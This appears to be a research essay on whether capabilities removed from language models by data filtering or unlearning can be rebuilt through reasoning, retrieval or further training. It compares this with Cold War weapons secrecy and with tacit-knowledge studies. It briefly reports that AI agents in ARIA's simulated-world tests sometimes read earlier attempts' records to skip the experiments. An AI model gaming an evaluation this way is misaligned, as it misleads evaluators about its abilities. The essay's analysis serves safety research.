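The results so far are modest. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once produced an answer in which light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics books without connecting the observations.

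Levine and colleagues ran a less ambitious test, giving their vintage models problems in Python, a programming language from 1991. No one could deduce Python's rules, because they are conventions its designers chose, so the researchers included example programs in the prompt. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern ones with the same architecture, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

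These failures would count heavily against the third premise if the models were competent reasoners. They aren't. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions from school science tests, where guessing gets about 25% right:

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
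| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions concern things that nobody knew in 1900, so the scores understate what the vintage models can do. Still, a model that can barely pass a school test was unlikely to discover relativity. The models are weak partly because their training texts were poorly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be much better than the current vintage models, but still far less capable than the models whose ability to rebuild removed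 capabilities worries safety researchers.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that the obstacle is more than a lack of scale. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. Einstein could not have deduced the starting assumptions of general relativity, because they were premises, and he had too few observations to infer them by induction. Zahavy concludes that a language model could plausibly make the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but could not come up with the assumptions itself.

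An experiment from July 2026 seems to support part of this. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of finding the single law behind them, it came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. But in May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan considers this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced new, small-scale abstractions. Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" therefore looks too strong, at least for mathematics.

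General relativity is an odd stand-in for an erased capability because Einstein needed an extraordinary idea but very few new measurements. Rebuilding a technical process after erasure would more often take a great many measurements and only ordinary ideas. A model could pass Hassabis's test without knowing the temperature at which a particular reaction works, and a model that failed it could still fill a small gap in a familiar procedure.

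Because vintage models know too little to reason well, and better reasoners have already read the answers, one solution is to invent something for a model to discover. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (June 2026), from the British government research funding agency ARIA, introduced tests in which AI agents explore simulated worlds. Each world has hidden rules that appear in no textbook, so an agent has to experiment to find them. But ARIA (2026) soon found another kind of leak, in which agents sometimes tried to read records of earlier attempts, when these were visible, instead of doing the experiments.

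### Looking it up

Most people would do what the agents did. A laboratory may need years to make a measurement that a reader can copy in seconds, so a fact that no one can reason out may still be easy to get. The fourth premise of the argument from competence is that the model or its user can obtain the facts that reasoning can't supply.

Shumailov and colleagues made an early version of this point in 2024. Besides the example of the tiger, their paper has a definition that matters here. They count as a model's knowledge all the information available to it, which includes the text in its prompt and any evidence it can retrieve as well as what its weights store. They write the effect of supplying erased knowledge as

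M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

where M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned one and x is a request that depends on the erased knowledge. With the right prompt, the unlearned model responds roughly as the original would have.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this a year later on their filtered models. They took 1,000 summaries of scientific papers from the WMDP biology forget set and had a language model write one multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the summary but trivial with it. In the "closed-book" version the models saw only the question, and in the "open-book" version they also saw the summary. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one, so filtering had removed the facts without removing the ability to understand a text that contained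 them.

This supports the fourth premise, though only for a simple task. The researchers picked the right summary for each question and made sure it gave away the answer. A user with a real project would have to find the relevant papers, notice where they disagree and combine them. Small models might do that badly, though a stronger model would probably do better. The test also doesn't show how much a model adds, since the questions were supposed to be trivial for any non-expert with the summary. A model would make more difference with papers that a non-expert can't follow.

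The filtered models resisted better when O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. These models often failed to answer even when the supplied text contained the answer. So a developer can make a model worse at using certain information as well as at remembering it, though this presumably also makes it less useful to biologists who want help with their reading. None of the models withstood further training combined with supplied text.

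Whether filtering limits a capability therefore depends partly on what the model can search. A company running a closed model can choose which sources its search tool reaches and check the results before the model sees them. The developer of an open-weight model can't control this, because anyone can connect the model to a search engine or paste in a paper. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers would have to keep filtering what goes into a model, and doubted that filters could catch everything. Whether a text is dangerous often depends on its context, and a user can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones. A user can also learn from a refusal that the question was important.

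Another limit of erasure is that removing a measurement from a model usually doesn't keep it secret. Developers take most of their training data from public text, so a measurement they need to erase has usually been published. Some of those pages will have since disappeared, and others may be in private collections that a company paid to use, but in most cases the user or the model's search tool can still get the figure by finding the right paper and recognising it. A measurement that was never published was never in the training data, so there is nothing to erase.

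## Weapon designs rebuilt from open sources

Governments tried to keep dangerous knowledge from people capable of working it out long before language models existed. During the Cold War, the United States classified nuclear weapon designs but kept teaching physics and engineering to anyone who enrolled. A physicist who had never seen a secret document was in roughly the same position as a model with filtered training data. Several such physicists tried to work out the classified designs, and they were far better reasoners than the models trained on old books.

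### A seminar in 1945

In the autumn of 1945, five faculty members and four graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave a series of talks on nuclear physics, including how the atomic bomb worked. None had been part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and none was an expert in the topics of the talks. They reasoned from physics published before the war and an official history that the government had released days after the bombing of Nagasaki. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), recounts that they arrived at an idea the government kept classified until 1951.

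Officials suspected a leak. When they asked how the group knew a production figure and a technical word, its leader, William Stephens, said the figure came from a newspaper and the word was in the dictionary. William Parsons, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, thought the physicists could try out guesses on former Los Alamos colleagues and learn from the conversation which ones were right. This was only a suspicion, but it makes the episode weaker evidence of what reasoning alone can do.

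Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, pointed out that the censors could not tell the authors exactly what to delete without revealing what was secret. The authors eventually dropped the whole section on bomb design. The book came out in late 1948, and hardly anyone noticed it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California tried something similar under controlled conditions. Four countries had nuclear weapons by then, and officials worried about an unknown number of others, the "Nth countries". The laboratory asked two physicists with new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources, with some computer support. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The fullest public account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that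 publishes declassified documents.

To prevent the kind of leak that Parsons had feared, the rules allowed the physicists to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would tell them they were on the right track. But according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could describe a test they wanted to run, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back. A real Nth country would have had to run the test itself. The experiment therefore shows what good physicists can do with both public literature and new test results, which is more than a reasoner working from existing knowledge alone would have.

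Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory staged a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They acknowledged that they had advantages over the Manhattan Project scientists because they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later research in related fields. They also noted possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. Government reviewers have blacked out the details, so it is hard to say how much the physicists worked out themselves and how much they learned from leaked information.

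### Would it have worked?

The public record doesn't settle this. Reviewers removed the main conclusions and nearly all the technical content from the laboratory's *Summary Report* of 1967, and the remaining text supports conflicting answers.

The popular account is that the physicists' design would have worked. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) states that they "could design a working atom bomb". Some official statements support this. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told government audiences that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice from the time called the design workable. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

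Wellerstein's *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) is much more sceptical, and draws on the surviving parts of a critique by two of the laboratory's experts. Using computer programs that the physicists did not have, the experts got different results for two of the physicists' figures, and they thought confidence in the predicted yield, the energy of the explosion, was unwarranted. Wellerstein also points out that "the same order of magnitude" could mean a yield well below that of the Hiroshima bomb, and concludes that there is no evidence the design was a success.

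That conclusion now looks slightly too strong, because the State Department notice and Frank's introduction to the briefings count as evidence. But neither gives a yield, and "success" may mean only that the experts found the design credible, as the assignment required. I read this as showing only that weapons experts took the design seriously but did not trust its numbers.

Such distrust is reasonable. Wellerstein explains that American and Soviet designers were confident in their weapons because they had calibrated their equations against a long series of nuclear tests. Those results have to be observed. Dobson and Selden believed their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to say the same of a hydrogen bomb.

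The experiment also had no control group. If three similar physicists had done the same work with access to the secret files, the difference between the two groups would have shown how much secrecy hindered the work.

### From a design to a device

Nobody tried to build the weapon. The experiment assumed that the Nth country already had laboratories, workshops and a production complex able to make five to ten weapons a year. According to an appendix to the report, the nuclear material would be the main expense. The estimate was about $60 million for the plants, at 1960s prices, and about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred employees. If "several hundred" means 300, one year of operation would take 100 times as much labour as the whole design.

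The National Security Archive reports that the final design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device. A country would still have had to obtain the material, organise the work and find people with the practical skill to do it, and the experiment tested none of this.

Three person-years is also an uncertain estimate of the design work itself. The team chose the harder of two approaches, partly because they found it more interesting, and the laboratory's critics said a government might care more about quick results. But the physicists were unusually able. Frank said they were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

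### The student's paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, set out to show that an average physics student could design a nuclear bomb on paper. He wanted the government to guard nuclear material more carefully. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise him but refused to give him classified information. Phillips used textbooks and declassified reports, and got some details by telephoning companies. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, an article in Princeton's alumni magazine, that Phillips filled one remaining gap with a guess.

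Dyson gave the paper an A, and newspapers called Phillips "the A-Bomb Kid". Someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to get the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. Lange writes that the public had finally understood that there were no nuclear secrets left.

Phillips's paper doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Dyson later wrote that its sketch was so rough that it made no sense to ask whether the bomb would explode. He was frightened by how quickly Phillips, who was 20, had collected the information. So Phillips showed that the information was easy to find, but not that he had put it together correctly. Experts with better programs and secret data did at least review the Livermore design.

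### The article the government tried to stop

Three years later the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said everything in it came from unclassified sources. The government went to court, arguing that it could censor even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous enough.

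In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) temporarily banned publication of Morland's article. He found that it contained vital concepts that did not appear in public sources, and the physicist Hans Bethe had told the court the same. This doesn't necessarily contradict Morland, because a concept that no public source states may still follow from several of them together. If that is how Morland found these concepts, the case is a good example of rebuilding a design from open sources.

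Warren thought this took skill. Morland had to tell relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and guess well. As another example, Warren cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

Warren did not think that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because that would also take a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. He worried that the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who left an elementary idea out of their equations, which nobody noticed for about a year.

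Warren also doubted that the information was easy to obtain, because only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first one. This argument is weaker, because by his own account a country must also have the industry and want the weapon. The small number is therefore little evidence of how well the idea was hidden.

The ban on Morland's article did not last. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another letter appeared in print, the government dropped its case, and the article came out in November 1979. By going to court, the government had also shown the public that Morland had discovered something important,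 a problem Bradbury had recognized in 1946.

### Harmless items, secret together

Officials treated the Argonne letter as secret even though anyone could look up the material it pointed to. Similarly, the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment is still classified, although the physicists were allowed to use only unclassified sources. Nuclear design falls under a special law, the Atomic Energy Act. For other national security information, the United States has a general rule called classification by compilation.

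Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13292 on classification, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must itself meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. The order's successor, Executive Order 13526, keeps the rule, and a NASA regulation restates it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013).

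The deductive closure Ω can express the idea. For a secret s and unclassified items a₁ to aₙ,

s ∈ Ω(K ∪ {a₁, …, aₙ}, R), but s ∉ Ω(K ∪ {aᵢ}, R) for any single item aᵢ

Here the knowledge, K, and the rules of inference, R, depend on the reader. A physicist may be able to work out the secret from a few documents that would mean nothing to a lawyer, so an official can't apply the rule without some idea of the reader's education.

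Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a study for the Department of Energy, argues that rules for classifying compilations usually cover up an earlier mistake. If an adversary can get all the pieces, classifying a particular collection of them achieves little. Quist starts from what classifiers call the "keystone" principle, that at least one key piece of any secret must stay secret. Wu and colleagues' condition for erasing a fact has the same form, since the developer must remove at least one premise from every derivation of that fact.

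Quist makes an exception for collections to which an expert has added something, for example by picking out the reliable information. Morland's article might qualify, given the skill Warren saw in it.

The keystone principle is hard to apply. Quist says that officials who classify information must assume a highly qualified reader who knows everything related that is already public. Before releasing the first piece, they must foresee every inference such a reader could draw. A developer choosing what to filter from training data faces much the same task.

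It is also hard to say how many unclassified pieces can be combined before the collection becomes sensitive. Quist cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and nobody can say whether a list of 23, or 499, should be classified. A real dispute of this kind reached the courts in 1982, after a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major US Army combat units. Army regulations described the rating of a single unit as unclassified. A lower court ordered the Army to release the list, reasoning that different people could each ask for one rating. The appeals court reversed the order, deferring to the Army's view that the whole list was sensitive.

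AI has made officials more nervous about compilation. In July 2026 the Pentagon took down 25 years of unclassified reports from its weapons-testing office because it feared AI could turn them into classified intelligence, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports* (2026). Critics objected that the removal made oversight harder. It also came late, since anyone could have saved copies while the reports were public.

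### Physicists and filtered models

Secrecy and erasure share a weakness because both remove sensitive information but leave the general knowledge that can be used to rebuild it. The United States could not have removed that knowledge without closing its physics departments, just as a developer can't remove school chemistry from a model and keep the model useful.

A developer has some options that a government lacks. Officials can't make physicists forget what they have read or remove published research from every library. O'Brien and colleagues could discard a good deal of harmless biology from the training data and still have a competent model. A physicist whose education had similar omissions would have started the Nth Country Experiment with large gaps in their knowledge. But Dobson and Selden could fill gaps by reading, so a filtered model with a search tool is a fairer comparison.

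The field also matters, because biology depends on experiment more than physics does. If three excellent physicists still needed test results from weapons designers, a biologist working only from general principles would probably get less far.

Tests of erased models are also easier to check than the Livermore design, because researchers usually have an answer key. The Livermore design was never detonated, and the only evidence that it would have worked is the judgement of a few experts, most of it still censored. The physicists themselves weren't told whether it would have worked until after their last briefing, and then they had to take Frank's word for it. Someone without their training would be even less able to judge a design from a language model.

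## Practical skill that documents do not carry

Dobson and Selden never had to build the bomb they designed. They would have needed machinists, chemists and assemblers to build it, and much of those workers' know-how was not in any library, open or secret. Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied, like a recipe or a table of melting points. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that nobody has written down, and that perhaps nobody can. A guest who finds the restaurant's recipe card may still ruin the soup because he lacks the cook's tacit knowledge.

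The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the historian Michael Dennis quotes Polanyi's summary that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had a political motive, because he feared that governments would try to plan science. Officials could hardly manage research from above if a researcher's skill was too personal for a state to possess.

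One of Polanyi's examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the left steers left, and the curve brings the bicycle upright. Polanyi worked out how the curve depends on the angle of the fall, but few cyclists know the rule. A beginner who memorises it will still fall off, because there is no time to apply it.

### Three reasons why nobody has written it down

The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

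Relational tacit knowledge is what one person could tell another but hasn't. Suppose a house guest can't light the oven because the host didn't think to mention that the knob has to be held in for ten seconds. One sentence would solve the problem, but the guest doesn't know to ask. People also withhold such knowledge on purpose.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Scientists may be able to describe it completely, but reading the description doesn't give anyone the skill.

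Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in that society. For example, a cyclist in heavy traffic has to judge whether a driver will give way, and the customs differ from city to city. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that the other two kinds of tacit knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do this for collective knowledge.

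Most real skills mix all three kinds of knowledge. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but someone who shares the customers' standards has to judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal. Learners usually can't tell which kind they lack, because they acquire all three by spending time with someone who has the skill. The difference matters for erasure because relational knowledge can enter a model's training data as soon as someone writes it down.

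### Seven laboratories and one laser

In 1970 Collins was looking for a thesis topic in his university's laboratories when he came across a group trying to copy a new kind of laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). This was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where earlier designs had failed. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had originated.

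The laser suited such a study. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise, because the device either worked or didn't. The Canadians published papers, spoke at conferences and received visitors, but Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always shows that its authors did the work but never includes enough for anyone else to repeat it.

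Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff. Collins traced twelve of these transfers, four of which involved people moving for a longer period. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but no working laser, and both attempts failed.

Even people who visited a successful laboratory often failed at first, because the builders didn't know what made their own lasers work. One of the Canadians learned only from experience that another group's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer, which people thought insignificant at the time. In another case, a laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be cut very precisely. One group that received the equations found this impossible. A second British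 group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some of the difficulty was secrecy. The universities were competing, and one scientist admitted that he always told the truth but not the whole truth. Collins wrote decades later that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational, so a longer and franker article might have helped. One appeared while he was writing, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory tried to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the measurements. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

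Personal contact may not have been necessary either. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, and Collins accepts that a group could reinvent the device without reading about it. He also says he chose an unusually suitable case, a new field in which few people had yet learned the necessary skills. The study is good evidence that the papers of 1970 were not enough, but much weaker evidence that no document could be.

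### Twenty years for one measurement

Physicists who wanted better mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors needed a material that keeps ringing for a long time after a blow. They measure this with a number called the quality factor, Q:

time for the ringing to fall to half its strength = Q × ln 2 / (π × frequency)

A team at Moscow State University reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire, which measure how slowly its vibrations die away. Nobody in the West got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999, about 20 years after the first such measurements. In a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, the ringing takes about 37 minutes to halve at the Russian value, compared with less than five minutes at the best Western one.

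Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group at Glasgow University that tried to close the gap. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high Q. The group then tried 20 ways of suspending a crystal the visitor had left behind, without success, and later learned from him that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

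Some of what he taught them could be written down in a few sentences, such as hanging the crystal on a very short thread and saving time by using a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. Other things were harder to put into words. The thread needed a trace of grease, and too much or too little spoiled the result. He sometimes applied it by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him and found that only some of them had the right kind of skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease was on each thread.

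The group's leader thought they had learned patience above all. They had tended to accept a low value if it came up several times in a morning, whereas their visitor would go on making tiny changes for days because he knew the higher value could be reached. Collins suggests that scientists could put some of this into their papers by reporting how many attempts a result took and how long each one lasted.

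Again, contact was not the only way. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently.

The sapphire case adds to the laser study by showing that people keep trying after many failures if they know that a thing can be done and roughly how hard it is. Dobson and Selden had the same advantage. If a procedure is erased from a model but the model still tells users that it works, they still have that encouragement. No developer could plausibly remove it for weapons that history books already describe.

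### Weapons programmes that struggled to move their own work

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) applies the idea of tacit knowledge to biological weapons in *Barriers to bioweapons*. She argues from past programmes that gathering the necessary information and expertise does not guarantee success, which also depends on how people work together. Her 2014 book of the same name compares the American and Soviet programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It draws on two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan and on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies.

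The cases closest to the laser study are transfers within a single programme. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to move development and production between sites, and both had long delays, repeated failures and high costs. The written instructions were incomplete. Laboratory workers adapt standard procedures to their own conditions and rarely record the changes, so another laboratory usually learns a procedure from someone who can demonstrate it.

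The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Its managers divided projects among distant facilities, and secrecy kept staff at one site from learning about progress at the others. Some staff falsified results. The programme started about 20 years before the American one, but by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same results. After an international treaty banned biological weapons in the 1970s, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, but it never produced the genetically engineered weapons it was working towards.

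Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed on a much smaller scale. The cult lost practical knowledge when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Whatever stopped that programme did not keep the cult from using a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground.

Civilian research papers record little of the work behind them. Scientists spent ten years preparing one influenza experiment and four more carrying it out, and their article in the journal *Science* filled eight pages. Before it was published, officials and researchers argued about whether terrorists could repeat the work by reading it. Kathleen Vogel, who also studies biological weapons, criticises threat assessments that consider technical factors but ignore the social setting in which people use them.

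### Was a lack of skill the reason?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reviewers admire the book but doubt that she isolates the cause of these failures. The political scientist Jacques Hymans complains that she never clearly defines success. For instance, she treats South Africa's programme as a failure, although it supplied assassination weapons, which was its main task. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that success means producing a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, only two of the five programmes succeeded, the American and the Soviet.

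Hymans also points to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, which he thinks might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Armies want weapons that have predictable effects and spare their own troops. A terrorist who only wants to kill many people needs neither, so the difficulties of military programmes may overstate how hard the task would be for a terrorist. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the release was an accident and that an agent alone is not a weapon. That settles what counts as a weapon, but a terrorist might still be able to kill many people without one.

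Poor management is another possible cause. Iraq's government replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. South Africa's programme was free of political interference, which allowed its director to cripple it. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thinks the Soviet programme had so many problems that he wonders how it produced anything useful. He considers the programme a poor test of what genetic engineering could do for a weapons maker.

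Bad management and missing practical skill partly overlap as explanations, because on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account bad management does its damage largely by preventing people from learning from one another. The distinction still matters, because if fear and disorder ruined these programmes, a small, well-run group might do much better with the same documents. The five cases differ in too many ways to show how much better. Bad management is a less likely explanation in the laser study, where competent physicists in ordinary laboratories also had trouble, but a laser is a much simpler project than a weapons programme.

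The small number of biological weapons programmes is even weaker evidence that skill is the barrier. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) counts only about two dozen countries that have had a programme since 1900, and most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff. It explains this mainly by saying that such weapons have little military use. Governments that didn't want the weapons had no reason to try making them, so their lack of a programme doesn't show that they lacked the skill.

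### Skill that people can buy

Tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read many papers from the Berkeley group that invented it. But according to Dennis, only people who had already built a cyclotron could build one elsewhere, and a laboratory in Washington brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a company can buy an accelerator without knowing how to build one.

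The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, changed in a similar way. At first each laboratory relied on the one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines. Collins lists such "turnkey" methods as one of four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. In the other three, people talk and watch one another until the hidden steps become obvious, science advances enough to explain what the experts were doing, or the skill spreads from person to person without anyone putting it into words.

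Li and colleagues rely partly on this trend to defend their test of hazardous knowledge, WMDP, against the objection that knowledge isn't the real obstacle. They expect automation, outsourcing and community laboratories to lower the practical barriers, and note that some knowledge helps people get past them. They also say their biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, such as how to work out why an experiment has failed. Strictly speaking, a fact with a written answer is no longer tacit, so these questions are better described as testing relational knowledge that somebody has since written down.

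Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire more practical skill than experts expect. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and can change as people handle it.

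According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create. PCR supports both sides, since its users no longer need to have trained with the inventor but do need training on the machine. The total skill required has surely fallen.

A machine also replaces the skill for only one step, so somebody still has to choose the steps, connect them and notice when a result is wrong. Cross and Carus quote researchers at Cambridge who think AI could help most with design but call the move to testing in the physical world "a significant pinch point". Manufacturers made PCR machines because thousands of laboratories wanted them, but a step that only a weapon maker needs has no comparable market. Kits and services will therefore probably replace the skills that harmless work also requires sooner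 than those that only weapons work requires.

People can also build a new skill out of old ones. Nobody on the Manhattan Project had made an atomic bomb before, but the physicists arrived with a lot of practical experience. Dennis notes that many American physicists had been radio amateurs, who could solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults. The first premise of the argument from competence, that a dangerous capability consists mostly of parts with harmless uses, therefore applies to practical skills as well as to facts.

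Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a nuclear weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He draws on the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how nuclear weapons designers acquire their judgement. His conclusion concerns governments, which can continue through years of failure, whereas a small group with little money might give up.

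### Deleting the text, and rebuilding it

If practical skill is the scarce part of a dangerous capability, a developer who erases every paper on the subject leaves the procedure as difficult to carry out as before. But rebuilding the text achieves no more than deleting it did. A model that reconstructs an erased procedure perfectly has only produced a document, and documents were not enough for the British laser builders.

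This weakens the third and fourth premises of the argument from competence, because a model may be able to work out or look up every missing fact and still leave its user without the capability. But it also makes it easier to believe the argument's conclusion that erasing the knowledge does not meaningfully limit the capability, since a lack of written knowledge seems not to have been what held users back.

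Scarce skill does not by itself make erasing the instructions pointless, because a task that requires both can be prevented by the lack of either. Suppose 1,000 people want to copy a difficult device and only ten have the skill. With the instructions, at most ten will succeed. If the instructions are erased and nobody can work them out, none will. The other 990 would fail either way. Erasure is pointless only if the skilled few can get the instructions elsewhere. They often can, since they are also the people best able to find a paper and understand it.

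Novices, the main concern of official policy, will probably fail if they lack the practical skill, whether the model still has the dangerous capability, has had it erased or has rebuilt it. A comparison of novices using the model before and after erasure could therefore find no difference even if the erasure had worked.

Relational knowledge is the exception, because text can carry it. The laboratory that couldn't cut its electrodes needed only to be told that a rough shape would do, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 for lack of that advice. Once someone publishes such advice, a model can learn it and pass it on to people who would never have met an expert. A developer can also filter it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works best on facts found in few documents, and practical advice is probably rarer in print than the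 procedures it belongs to. Written advice on what goes wrong may therefore be a better target for erasure than the procedures, though nobody has tested this.

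## Whether a weapon can be uninvented

Uninvention is the loss of practical skill that occurs when the people who know how to make something retire and nobody replaces them, even though the textbooks remain. If this happened to a weapon, a later generation would have to rebuild the capability from the surviving documents, much as a model might have to rebuild an erased procedure from the knowledge it kept. Erasing a procedure from a model differs from uninvention because it deletes text but leaves every skilled person in place.

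In a 1995 article, MacKenzie and Spinardi, the sociologists on whom Dennis drew, disputed the usual view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. The article was reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they call that view "largely wrong".

### How a weapon could be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that making a nuclear weapon takes both explicit and tacit knowledge. Widely copied explicit knowledge will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge survives only if its holders pass it on, usually by working alongside their successors. After a long enough pause in weapons work, perhaps two generations, the last holders would be dead. A government that wanted the weapons again could still read the documents, but its scientists would have to develop the tacit knowledge themselves.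 MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason why this should be easier than it was the first time. The scientists would be partly reinventing the weapon, and the result might differ from the original.

They compare this to making Stone Age flint tools. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill, but they can't be sure they work flint as their ancestors did.

If the argument is right, newcomers should find a bomb hard to build even with good documents, and copying an existing bomb should also be difficult. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence in the history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers and the experience of later nuclear states.

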